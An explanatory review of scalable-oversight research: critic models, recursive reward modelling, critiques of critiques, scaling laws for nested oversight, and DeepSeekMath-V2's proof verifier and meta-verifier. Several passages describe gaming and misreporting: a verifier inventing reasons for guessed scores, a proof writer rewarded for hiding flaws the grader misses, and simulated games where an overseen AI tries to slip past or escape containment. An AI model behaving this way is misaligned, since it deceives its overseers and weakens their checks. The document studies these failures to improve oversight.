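A higher bonus favours longer critiques, which are more likely to include the real bug but also imaginary ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by changing the bonus, without retraining the critic. They did not know which setting was best for training an agent. To find out, they would have had to collect separate judgements and train a separate agent for each setting, which was too expensive.

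Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them and less often added their own. Their critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though more than critiques by people working alone. This supports the idea that evaluators can stop some of an assistant's mistakes from reaching the next agent. It is weaker evidence that evaluators can catch bugs the critic misses, because the contractors added few comments.

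### Whether people judge better with help

Saunders and colleagues' labellers were stricter when they had help. On their own, they found faults in 54% of the model's summaries and rated these summaries 5.6 out of 7 on average. With help, they found faults in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. The test with planted flaws suggests that many of the additional faults were real, but the lower ratings were not necessarily more accurate.

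The results were weaker for comparisons, which reward models usually learn from. The researchers took the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the right answer and tested whether critiques brought a single person closer to it. Critiques written by people did, but those written by models made only a small difference, which could have been chance. The researchers abandoned the experiment because detecting any effect took so much labelling.

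McAleese and colleagues had a more encouraging result when they ran CriticGPT on a large number of answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated as flawless. Most of the answers had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique in front of them. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave such a low rating to only 6% of the answers first rated as flawless.

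The difference probably overstates how much the critiques improved anyone's judgement. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and these were presumably worse than average. Contractors may also have accepted some problems that were not real, since nobody had planted known faults in these answers. But a critic that only picked out answers deserving a second look would still be useful for checking training data.

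An assistant is of limited use to people who know too little about the subject. Leike told Filan about preliminary experiments in which people who could not program used an assistant to look for problems in code, but did not know what to ask it. Evaluators at the higher levels of a chain could have a similar problem, because the work they judge will be increasingly far from anything they understand.

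### Training an agent on assisted judgements

None of these results shows that training an agent on assisted judgements would improve it. Saunders and colleagues left such training as a possible next step. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better agent, because a direct test would have been expensive. They acknowledged that critics might remove some human biases from the training data but introduce consistent new ones, which could make the agent worse. Both groups left open whether adding critics of critics would help.

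Saunders and colleagues simulated a small amount of training pressure by having a model write several summaries and keeping the one whose critique named the least serious fault, as judged by a person. Choosing from four summaries gave better results than choosing from two. Choosing from eight may have been worse than choosing from four, though the data were noisy. One would expect such a decline if heavier selection begins to favour summaries whose faults the critic fails to state.

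OpenAI had already trained an agent on judgements made with a model's help, but on a task that the researchers had split up. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A fixed rule cut each book into short passages. The model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary of the book remained. People compared summaries from every level, judging each only against the text the model had worked from, which at the higher levels consisted of the model's own earlier summaries. The researchers then trained the model on these comparisons.

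The summaries became easier to judge only because the task had become smaller. During training, nobody had to compare a book's summary with the whole book, which would have made each judgement more than fifty times as expensive. In full recursive reward modelling, people would split up only the evaluation. Wu and colleagues argue that their method counts as recursive reward modelling if the lower-level summaries are there to help the evaluator, but they also describe it as amplification with a fixed way of dividing the task.

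For the final test, the researchers chose 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had never seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got six out of seven, and more than 15% got five. Some human summaries got the same ratings, but the model's were much worse on average and often read like lists of events.

The largest model did much better after training on people's comparisons than a version that only imitated human summaries, although it had also learned from more data. This shows that training on such judgements can produce a better agent, but it is less clear how much the model's help contributed. A version trained only on the opening part of each book, typically ten to thirteen passages and one summary combining them, did about as well as versions trained on whole books. Wu and colleagues also did not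 train an agent on the judgements of people who had read the books, so nobody knows how much quality was lost by relying on the model's summaries.

Summaries of whole books got significantly lower ratings than summaries of smaller parts, which the researchers attributed to errors accumulating at each level. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, someone asks for a character's hand in a dance. The model saw only that passage and described it as a marriage proposal. Someone who checked the next level's summary against this one would have no reason to notice the mistake. Splitting up the book also hides anything that builds gradually. Small signs that two characters are falling in love may each be too minor for a chapter summary, even if the romance is a main theme of the book.

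### Code review since CriticGPT

Reviewers now have far more AI-written code to check. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues also found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. Code from automated accounts received far fewer comments still.

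AI companies have partly responded by having models review code. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, has described stages of AI adoption in companies and placed Anthropic at the third. Bodkin and colleagues report that companies at this stage rely on automatic reviews and control what goes into the agents, while people step in only for exceptions. They also quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that there is "really no choice" but to ask another copy of the company's Astra model to read the first copy's output.

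In the CriticGPT experiments, by contrast, a person decided which comments to keep. If people look only at exceptions, they will not see a bug that both the coding model and the reviewing model have missed. Their ability to judge code may also weaken. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which using AI while learning a new programming library impaired developers' ability to read and debug code. If reviewers lose these skills too, they will find it harder to overrule the assistants they depend on.

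### Judging research

In one of the main examples in the 2018 proposal, Leike and colleagues imagined one agent that runs experiments and writes a paper, and another that reviews it. The reviewer would check that the first agent had run the experiments correctly and reported the results accurately, and that the paper was clear, interesting and novel. They expected reviewing to be much easier than writing an excellent paper, which takes expertise, brilliance and hard work. Peer reviewers already assess papers routinely. In 2023 Leike told Filan the same was true of alignment research, although he added that judging it was not easy and that experts disagreed about the most promising directions.

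In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well people and models judge research before it is carried out. They had an Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, write 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from one to five, with four researchers assigned to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

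Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for judgements in which a researcher was strongly confident. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the weakest about 41%. A model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60% on a test of this size, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance.

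The models fell short partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed some models' estimates by as much as 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues thought future models could close the gap with people, but warned that the test has too few pairs to show much about how the models compare with one another.

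A model with good judgement can still score low, because the labels are researchers' opinions. Before their discussions, the researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the judges did not have enough resources to form a considered opinion. Even considered opinions of untested ideas can be wrong. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) cites earlier work in which judgements of ideas often flipped once researchers had carried them out.

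The disagreement among experts is a more basic problem for recursive reward modelling than the models' low scores. If people judge almost at random without help, their judgements cannot train a good assistant, and it is hard to tell whether an assistant is helping. But a finished paper contains results that a proposal lacks, so people may still find reviewing papers easier than writing them, as Leike and colleagues assumed.

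Experts can see some differences in quality between human and AI research ideas. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts assessed AI proposals and human papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. An evaluator who judged mainly by presentation would have overrated the AI proposals, and an agent trained on such judgements would learn to improve its writing more than its ideas.

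AI judgement looks more useful where researchers can measure the results. *The Tasteful Agent* tests models on choices that agents faced partway through long tasks, and uses the recorded outcomes to determine which option was better. Advice from a model trained to make better choices raised another agent's success rate from 14.6% to 33.7%. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had found a method for reducing deception in a model, and that the method worked better than ideas from experienced researchers.

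Both successes relied on outcomes that researchers could measure without asking a person which work was better, so they do not show that an assistant would help people judge research whose success is hard to measure. Anthropic describes measuring the success of alignment research as "enormously challenging", even though benchmarks now exist for common failures such as deception.

### Use by AI companies

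In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues wrote that "there is no documented case" of leading AI companies using scalable oversight protocols in production. The published experiments are consistent with this. CriticGPT came close to production use, because its developers tested it on ChatGPT's training data, but they did not train a new version of ChatGPT on the judgements made with its help. In April 2026 Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* still described scalable oversight as a research area.

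Anthropic's automatic code reviews are a partial exception, since they use AI critics on real code. But the reports describe checking code before people use it. Recursive reward modelling requires people to use the critics' help to make judgements that then train another model, and the reports do not describe this. Companies could be doing it without having published an account.

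## Critiques of critiques: whether a longer chain of judges helps

The experiments with summaries and code used a single critic, whose comments people could mostly check. Higher up a chain of assistants, people may be unable to judge the critic either. A second critic could then review the first, a third could review the second, and so on, so that a person has to judge only the last review.

A longer chain of judges can help only if judging a critique is easier than writing one. A reviewer looking for a mistake in a long proof may have to read hundreds of lines, but one checking the claim that line 212 divides by zero can go straight to that line. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) proposes that critiquing a critique can be easier than critiquing the original work, and that the same can hold at each further level. The paper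 compares this to managers who assess their subordinates' assessments instead of going through the details themselves. The advantage is less clear when a critique reports no fault, because the reviewer then has no particular line to check.

### People judging people

The chain in these experiments starts with an answer to a multiple-choice question and the reasoning behind it. To write a critique, a participant compares two such answers and gives their own. To write a critique of critiques, a participant reads the same two answers and two critiques of them, then gives an answer. For a third-level critique, the participant also reads two critiques of critiques. Because every level ends in an answer, the researchers could compare levels by how often that answer was right.

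Participants can reject everything they have read and choose another option, which the judge in a debate cannot do. Participants at each level also consider the whole question again, rather than splitting up the evaluation as in recursive reward modelling.

The 32 participants had bachelor's degrees, and most had worked full-time labelling data. They did five tasks of 64 questions each, taken from Chinese school, university and civil service exams.

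A critique of critiques takes five pieces of work: two answers, two critiques and the final judgement. Since a majority vote can also improve accuracy, Wen, Lou and colleagues compared each level with votes that took about the same effort. For five pieces of work, one vote was among five independent answers, and another was among three critiques of the same two answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the better of these two votes in the last column.

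| Task | One answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Best vote of equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rose from level to level in every task, but voting produced most of the same gain. Outside mathematics, critiques of critiques beat the best vote by at most one question, or about 1.6 percentage points, and in Chinese reading they did not beat it at all.

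The researchers tried a third level on two of the tasks. Accuracy reached 93.8% in mathematics and 67.2% in English reading, compared with 91.2% and 63.3% for the best votes among seven pieces of work. Both results favour the third level, but only by two or three questions out of 64, so a different set of questions could easily have erased the leads.

Wen, Lou and colleagues also compared each judge with a simple vote among all the answers the judge had read. In mathematics, critiques of critiques scored 90.6% and the vote scored 81.3%. They took this as a sign that judges contribute insights of their own. However, the vote gives the two original answers as much weight as the two critiques, which are more accurate. In all five tasks, the vote did worse than a single critique would have done, so beating it is weak evidence that another level of judges helps.

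Judging did not take longer at higher levels, although there was more to read. In Chinese reading, the average time fell from 17.8 minutes for an answer to 10.3 minutes for a critique of critiques. This supports the claim that the last judge's task gets easier. The whole chain still takes several times as much work as one answer, but that matters less if models do the lower levels and only the last judge is a person.

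Critiques can also be used where majority voting can't, an advantage that these tasks don't show. People can vote on which of four options is right, but if ten people each write a business plan, there is no majority answer. A critique can still point out that one of the plans ignores a competitor.

### People judging models

To approximate scalable oversight more closely, the researchers chose harder questions, on which models did better than the participants. Two versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, wrote the answers and all the critiques except the last, which a person wrote. The two versions have 7 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The table again gives accuracy in per cent.

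| Task and model | Model's own answer | Person alone | Person's critique | Critique of critiques | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 46.1 | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 63.3 | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B | 52.3 | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 65.6 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Encouragingly, people could improve on models that were better at the task than they were. In ten of the twelve comparisons, people's answers were right more often than the model outputs they had just read. With the larger model on mathematics, someone who would have scored 43.8% alone scored 68.8% after reading two of the model's answers, about five points better than the model.

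Further levels added much less. In three of the four rows, people did worse at the third level than at the second. For example, accuracy on mathematics with the larger model fell from 70.3% to 65.6%. In the other row, people did poorly at the second level and best at the third. Differences of a few questions are too small to show that a third level does harm, but they do not support the hypothesis that each new level makes judging easier.

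The researchers did not compare these results with a vote among several answers from the same model, using equal effort, so generating more answers might have helped as much as the critiques. They also removed questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, since uniform outputs would reveal little about critique. But questions that a model always gets wrong are particularly important for oversight, because its answers may all agree and its critiques may well repeat the mistake.

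### Models judging models

When Wen, Lou and colleagues had a range of models do all the judging on five public question sets, critiques at any level mostly failed to improve on the models' first answers.

Results were somewhat better on questions that a model had answered correctly at least once but less than 70% of the time. On competition mathematics, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 rose from 31.7% to 34.6% with critiques, then to 35.2% and 35.9% at the next two levels. Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, gained much more from the first critique on questions that invite common misconceptions, rising from 24.7% to 40.0%. It then fell to 34.7% at the second level and rose to 37.3% at the third.

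The judges' accuracy depended on whether the inputs they read were right, which helps to explain this. When exactly one of the two inputs was right, Qwen gave the right answer 55.5% of the time in its first critique and 52.3% at the third level. When both were wrong, Qwen was right only 1% to 2% of the time at every level, while Gemma was right 13.6% of the time in its first critique but only 2.7% at the third level. The extra levels seem to have made Gemma more likely to accept whatever its inputs agreed on.

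*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods in which models evaluate other models' judgements, concludes that stacking such judges has limited value. The models share biases, and the upper layers mostly check judgements for consistency rather than truth. That fits the results for Qwen and Gemma, although both are small by current standards and neither was trained to critique.

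### What exam questions leave untested

An exam question gives researchers a correct answer to check the judge's verdict against, but it also makes judging easier. The judge knows that one of a few options is right, and two conflicting answers often narrow the choice further, so a judge who learns nothing from the critiques can still work out the answer. None of this is true of a review of a large program, where the number of faults is unknown and the judge may be unable to write any part of the program.

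The people and models in these experiments were also trying to judge correctly. Wen, Lou and colleagues did not train an agent on the final judgements, so they could not see whether the agent would learn to exploit the critics' blind spots. They acknowledge that their scheme would not eliminate reward hacking.

Critiques can also make judges agree too much. In a small experiment in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper based on the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have cleared up misunderstandings or drawn everyone's attention to the same few issues. It is hard to tell which without a correct rating for comparison. A second level of judges who read the four reviews based on the critique could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

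### Checking a single claimed fault

Stronger evidence supports a narrower claim, that ruling on one specific fault is easier than solving the problem. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) had eight models set one another mathematics problems and criticise the solutions. A critic had to support each claim with evidence, such as a counterexample or a wrong step in the algebra, that a judge could check against a short excerpt. Other models ruled on the claim, and people decided when those models disagreed.

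The eight models differed much more as problem solvers than as critics. According to GPT-5.4, a stronger model, the share of their answers that were correct ranged from 16% to 99%, while it agreed with 88% to 96% of their critiques. When a single model made all the rulings, the resulting ranking of the models' ability almost exactly matched the ranking from human rulings, even when that model was GPT-3.5, the weakest of the eight. However, a ranking of eight models can be right despite a fair number of wrong rulings, and the human judges were allowed to use language models, so the match is weak evidence of what people could do unaided.

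Marro and colleagues restrict their claim to fields in which wrong answers contain errors that someone can check locally. Mathematics and programming often qualify, while ethics and policy analysis may not. The guarantee is also one-sided. A confirmed fault shows that an answer is wrong, but an answer without one may still be wrong because the critics may have missed a fault.

This is a serious limitation because critics tend to miss faults more often than they invent them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), model critics assessed proposed answers to puzzles and programming problems. Across five pairings of models, they endorsed between 22% and 53% of the wrong answers but objected to only 1% to 16% of the right ones. When a critic endorses a wrong answer, a higher-level judge has no claim to check, so judging the critique is about as hard as writing it.

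### Nested oversight

In the experiments by Wen, Lou and colleagues, the judges at the top of the chain were no more capable than those at the bottom, but in recursive reward modelling each new agent should be more capable than the last. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call such a chain nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next.

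To estimate how often this would succeed, Engels and colleagues treated oversight as a game between an overseer and the model it oversees. They rated both sides on the Elo scale, which chess players use. The overseer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings:

1 / (1 + 10^((overseen model's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven.

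Each model received one rating as an overseer and another for when it was being overseen, and the researchers compared both with its general Elo rating on Chatbot Arena. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off when further ability no longer helped. In a simple counting game with a known best strategy, the ratings roughly followed this pattern.

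They then used four games that resemble oversight. In Debate, the judge is the overseer. In Mafia, a group tries to identify a hidden opponent. In Backdoor Code, the overseer inspects programs for planted faults. In Wargames, the overseer tries to contain an AI in a simulated company.

More capable models were better overseers in all four games, but how quickly each side improved with capability varied by game. In Debate and Wargames, the overseen side gained little or nothing from greater ability. In Mafia, both sides improved, the overseers faster. In Backdoor Code, the overseen side improved faster because stronger models more often produced a program that met the task's basic requirements. Programs that met those requirements were no more likely to get past the overseer when a stronger model had written them.

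### The best number of steps

A nested chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps makes each one easier, because the judge and the model it judges are closer in ability, but it also adds chances to fail.

Which effect is larger depends on whether the game favours the overseer. Suppose that an extra point of general ability is worth one point in the game to either side, and call the overseer's advantage over an equally capable opponent its head start. Over n equal steps, the chance of success is then

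[1 / (1 + 10^((gap / n − head start) / 400))]^n

where the gap is the difference in general rating between the first overseer and the final model. Three examples show how the best number of steps varies.

| Gap and head start | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap 400, no head start | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Gap 400, head start 400 | 50.0% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 52.0% | 44.0% |
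| Gap 1,200, head start 400 | 1.0% | 5.8% | 12.5% | 16.8% | 19.2% |

Without a head start, a single step is best, because each step has at most an even chance of success, however small it is, and every step must succeed. With a head start, the best number of steps grows with the gap, from two at 400 points to six at 1,200. Choosing the right number of steps can improve the odds, but the six-step chain still fails four times in five, too often to be safe.

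Engels and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the slopes they had measured. They estimated that, with the best number of steps for each game, the chance of overseeing a model 400 points stronger was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random.

In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, the best number of steps rose with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a middle range of gaps, and one step was best above that range. The overseers in that game begin with an advantage but lose it as models become more capable, so extra steps at the top of the chain occur where the overseer is weakest.

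These percentages are not forecasts for real systems. The general ratings of the models in the study spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond the observed range. The researchers tested only single steps and calculated the results for chains by assuming that the outcome of one step does not affect the next. They also instructed models to act as adversaries but did not train them to, so a model with adversarial aims of its own might perform differently. The more robust finding is that the best depth depends on the task, and that a developer can measure the relevant slopes before building a chain.

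### Depth compared with breadth

There is some evidence outside these games for keeping the capability gap between successive models small. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well models find errors in solutions to difficult mathematics problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were all better at spotting errors by Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, than errors by the other two. As a checker, Sonnet 4 marked the great majority of steps as correct and could not identify the stronger models' errors, which suggests that an overseer so much weaker than the model it checks contributes little, whatever judges come after it in the chain.

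If the judges are all about equally capable, it may be better to use extra effort to collect more independent judgements at the same level. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) compared voting with self-critique as ways of producing training data for a model that checks mathematical solutions step by step. For voting, a model checked each solution 16 times and the majority decided whether each step was correct. For self-critique, the model checked each solution once, critiqued its own check and revised it. Both methods produced better checkers than single checks did, and voting on each step worked best, scoring 67.5 out of 100 compared with 63.9 for single checks. However, voting had an advantage in this comparison because 16 checks use far more computing power than one check and a revision.

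A fairer test of depth is whether critique improves on voting alone. The researchers took a check that agreed with the majority on whether the whole solution was correct, then had the model critique it. This raised the score of one kind of checker from 66.6 to 66.9, but lowered the score of another kind, which writes out its reasoning, from 65.0 to 63.7. Voting also has a weakness. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded a model directly for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, it learned after about 150 training steps to give the same wrong answer every time.

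For critiques of a single piece of work, the evidence favours one or two levels, with several independent judgements at each. A third level gave people at best a small advantage over voting, and it usually did not help them judge models. This is consistent with Leike's expectation that many tasks would need chains of three to five levels, because assistants that each evaluate one part of the work give the judge new information, while another review of the same answer may only repeat what the judge has already read. In the terms used by Engels and colleagues, a longer chain is worth building where such assistants give the overseer a head start that lasts as the models become more capable.

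## DeepSeekMath-V2: a proof grader and a second model that checks it

The experiments on critiques of critiques did not train an agent on the judges' verdicts, so they could not show whether an agent would learn to exploit them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has trained a model this way on mathematical proofs. In its DeepSeekMath-V2 system, released in November 2025, one model writes proofs in ordinary language, a second grades them, and a third checks whether the faults the grader reports are real.

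The method in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) has much the same structure as recursive reward modelling, though the paper does not call it that. People train models to evaluate proofs, and those models supply the reward for training an agent that writes them. The main difference is that the models gradually take over the judging, whereas in recursive reward modelling they help a person do it.

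Developers usually train models to do mathematics by comparing their final answers with known ones. This doesn't work for proofs, which often have no final answer to compare. A correct answer can also come from faulty reasoning. Shao and colleagues found that models trained on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious errors.

### Training the grader

The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that require a proof and had an earlier DeepSeek model attempt them. Mathematical experts then scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error got 0.

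The grader, called the verifier, reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis of the proof's faults, and gives a score. It does not see a reference solution. At first, its reward was

R_format × R_score

R_format is 1 if the analysis has the required layout and 0 otherwise. R_score is one minus the difference between the verifier's score and the experts' score.

This reward doesn't depend on which faults the verifier reports. Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0 because its fourth step divides by a number that could be zero. A verifier that gives the proof 0 but blames the second step, which is correct, still earns the full reward. The verifier could therefore learn to guess scores from a proof's general appearance and make up the reasons. Anyone who relied on its analysis would repair the wrong step.

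To close this loophole, experts also scored the verifier's analyses, judging whether the reported faults existed and whether they justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these judgements. Its score became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Here is how the two rewards compare for the worthless proof, assuming that the layout is correct.

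| Verifier's analysis | R_score | R_meta | Reward without meta-verification | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 0 and reports the real fault | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives 0 and reports only an invented fault | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives 0 and reports one real and one invented fault | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gives 1 and reports no fault | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows a limit of meta-verification. The meta-verifier's instructions require it to accept any analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors. This keeps its task easy, but it means only R_score, which comes from the experts, penalises the verifier for missing a fault.

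With the new reward, the meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs kept out of training, and the verifier graded proofs as accurately as before. But the verifier had been trained to get high scores from the meta-verifier, so some of the improvement could come from learning what the meta-verifier wrongly accepts.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *AdvancedMathBench*. They trained another verifier with both kinds of reward and compared its verdicts with those of experts. The verifier rejected 67.3% of flawed proofs when they rewarded only its verdicts, and 72.1% when they also rewarded its reasons. With the added reward, it also accepted slightly more of the valid proofs. The test had only 94 proofs, so the gain is only a few proofs, but it suggests that training a grader to give sound reasons can improve its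 verdicts too.

### Rewarding the proof writer for admitting faults

The verifier then served as the reward model for the proof writer, and at first its score was the writer's entire reward. The writer could use the verifier's criticisms to improve a proof, but when asked to assess its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

Shao and colleagues therefore had the writer follow each proof with an assessment in the verifier's format, including a score. If the layout is correct, the writer's reward is

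0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The verifier assigns the proof score. The self-assessment score is calculated by subtracting the difference between the writer's own score and the verifier's from one, then multiplying the result by the quality of the assessment, as judged by meta-verification. The table assumes that a writer who admits a fault names a real one.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Reward |
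|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

A writer that produces a worthless proof earns 0.24 if it grades the proof as worthless and nothing if it claims the proof is correct. A correct proof earns much more, so the writer does best by looking for faults and fixing them before it finishes.

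But the reward trains the writer to agree with the verifier, which is the same as being honest only when the verifier is right. Suppose the verifier misses a fatal flaw in a proof and gives it a score of 1. A writer that claims the proof is correct earns the full reward of 1, while one that admits the flaw and gives itself 0 earns only 0.76, so the reward favours hiding the flaw.

Shao and colleagues include the grading rules in the proof-writing model's prompt to make it "explicitly aware of its reward function". In the experiments with OpenAI's o3, a growing dependence on beliefs about the grader was a reason for concern. Such dependence does less harm in a system whose only task is to write proofs, as long as the grader is accurate.

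### Labelling proofs without people

As the writer improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. The researchers first responded by running the verifier several times on each proof and showing the experts the faults it reported. This stage came closest to recursive reward modelling, because people judged proofs with a model's help and their judgements trained the next verifier.

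The researchers then noticed that the experts' remaining work, deciding whether the reported faults were real, was what the meta-verifier already did. They replaced the experts with the following procedure:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault m times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
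3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof receives that score. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the proof receives 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or is left out of the training data.

Unlike a majority vote, this lets a few analyses overrule the rest. Suppose n is 8 and k is 2. If six analyses accept a proof but two give it 0 for the same division by zero, and the meta-verifier confirms both, the proof is labelled 0. This makes sense in mathematics, where one fatal error invalidates a proof however many readers miss it.

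Repeating the analysis helps most with faults that the verifier finds only occasionally. If each analysis independently has a 10% chance of finding a fault, the chance that all of them miss it is 43% with eight analyses but only about 0.1% with 64.

If the verifier cannot recognise some kind of error, however, every analysis will miss it. The meta-verifier then has nothing to check, the flawed proof is labelled correct, and the next verifier learns to accept proofs like it. R_score would have penalised the verifier for this if an expert had labelled the proof, but the automatic label comes from a model that may have missed the same error.

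This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks, but give no figures.

People therefore moved from judging proofs to judging reported faults, and finally to writing the rules and checking the results. Leike wanted human judgements to support every level of a chain, but in DeepSeek's last two rounds, the labels depended on what the models had learned from expert judgements in earlier rounds, when the proofs were easier to grade. The verifier had to apply what it had learned to harder proofs without further correction.

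### Competition results

For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 analyses of each. It revises the most promising proofs in response to the analyses and adds the new versions to the pool. It repeats this until one proof passes all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds. A single model writes, checks and revises the proofs.

Mathematical experts graded the best proof for each problem. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It also solved four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and part of a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score that year was 90.

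These results are encouraging because human experts gave the final grades. The system had trained on the verifier's scores and then selected proofs by how well they did on the model's own checks. If it had mainly learned to exploit errors that the verifier misses, many of the selected proofs should have passed all 64 checks but failed the experts' grading. Instead, the problems that the experts considered fully solved had proofs that passed every check. On the other problems, the model had typically identified real faults in its own proofs.

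The three competitions have only 24 problems between them, though, and all have known solutions that experts can compare with a proof. Shao and colleagues also did not train a proof writer without meta-verification, so it is unclear how much the second check contributed. Some of their other comparisons are weaker evidence because the system's own verifier did the grading. These include the finding that DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote better proofs than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese school competition.

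### Stricter checking and formal proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* has 245 proof problems from university courses, textbooks, doctoral exams and a student contest. To grade the answers, Kong and colleagues trained a verifier on about 2,000 proofs annotated by experts, along with some repaired ones. A proof passes only if all eight of the verifier's independent runs accept it.

On the 94 test proofs, this rule raised the share of flawed proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%. If eight checks each accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and made their mistakes independently, all eight would accept a valid proof only about 19% of the time. They would also let through almost no flawed proofs, but 15% still passed. Runs of the same model evidently tend to make the same mistakes. DeepSeek's 64 analyses probably do too, so the 0.1% chance of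 missing a fault in the earlier example is too low.

Kong and colleagues also used a meta-verifier in training, but gave it experts' accounts of each proof's faults. It could therefore penalise missed faults as well as invented ones, and it agreed with people's assessments 96.7% of the time. However, an expert must first analyse every proof used in training, which DeepSeek wanted to avoid.

They also tested 11 general-purpose models as graders on 888 proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but only 55.1% when only rejections with sound reasons counted. Averaged over all the models, requiring sound reasons lowered the rejection rate by 12.3 percentage points. Even strong models often reach the right verdict with wrong or incomplete reasons, which supports DeepSeek's decision to check the reasons.

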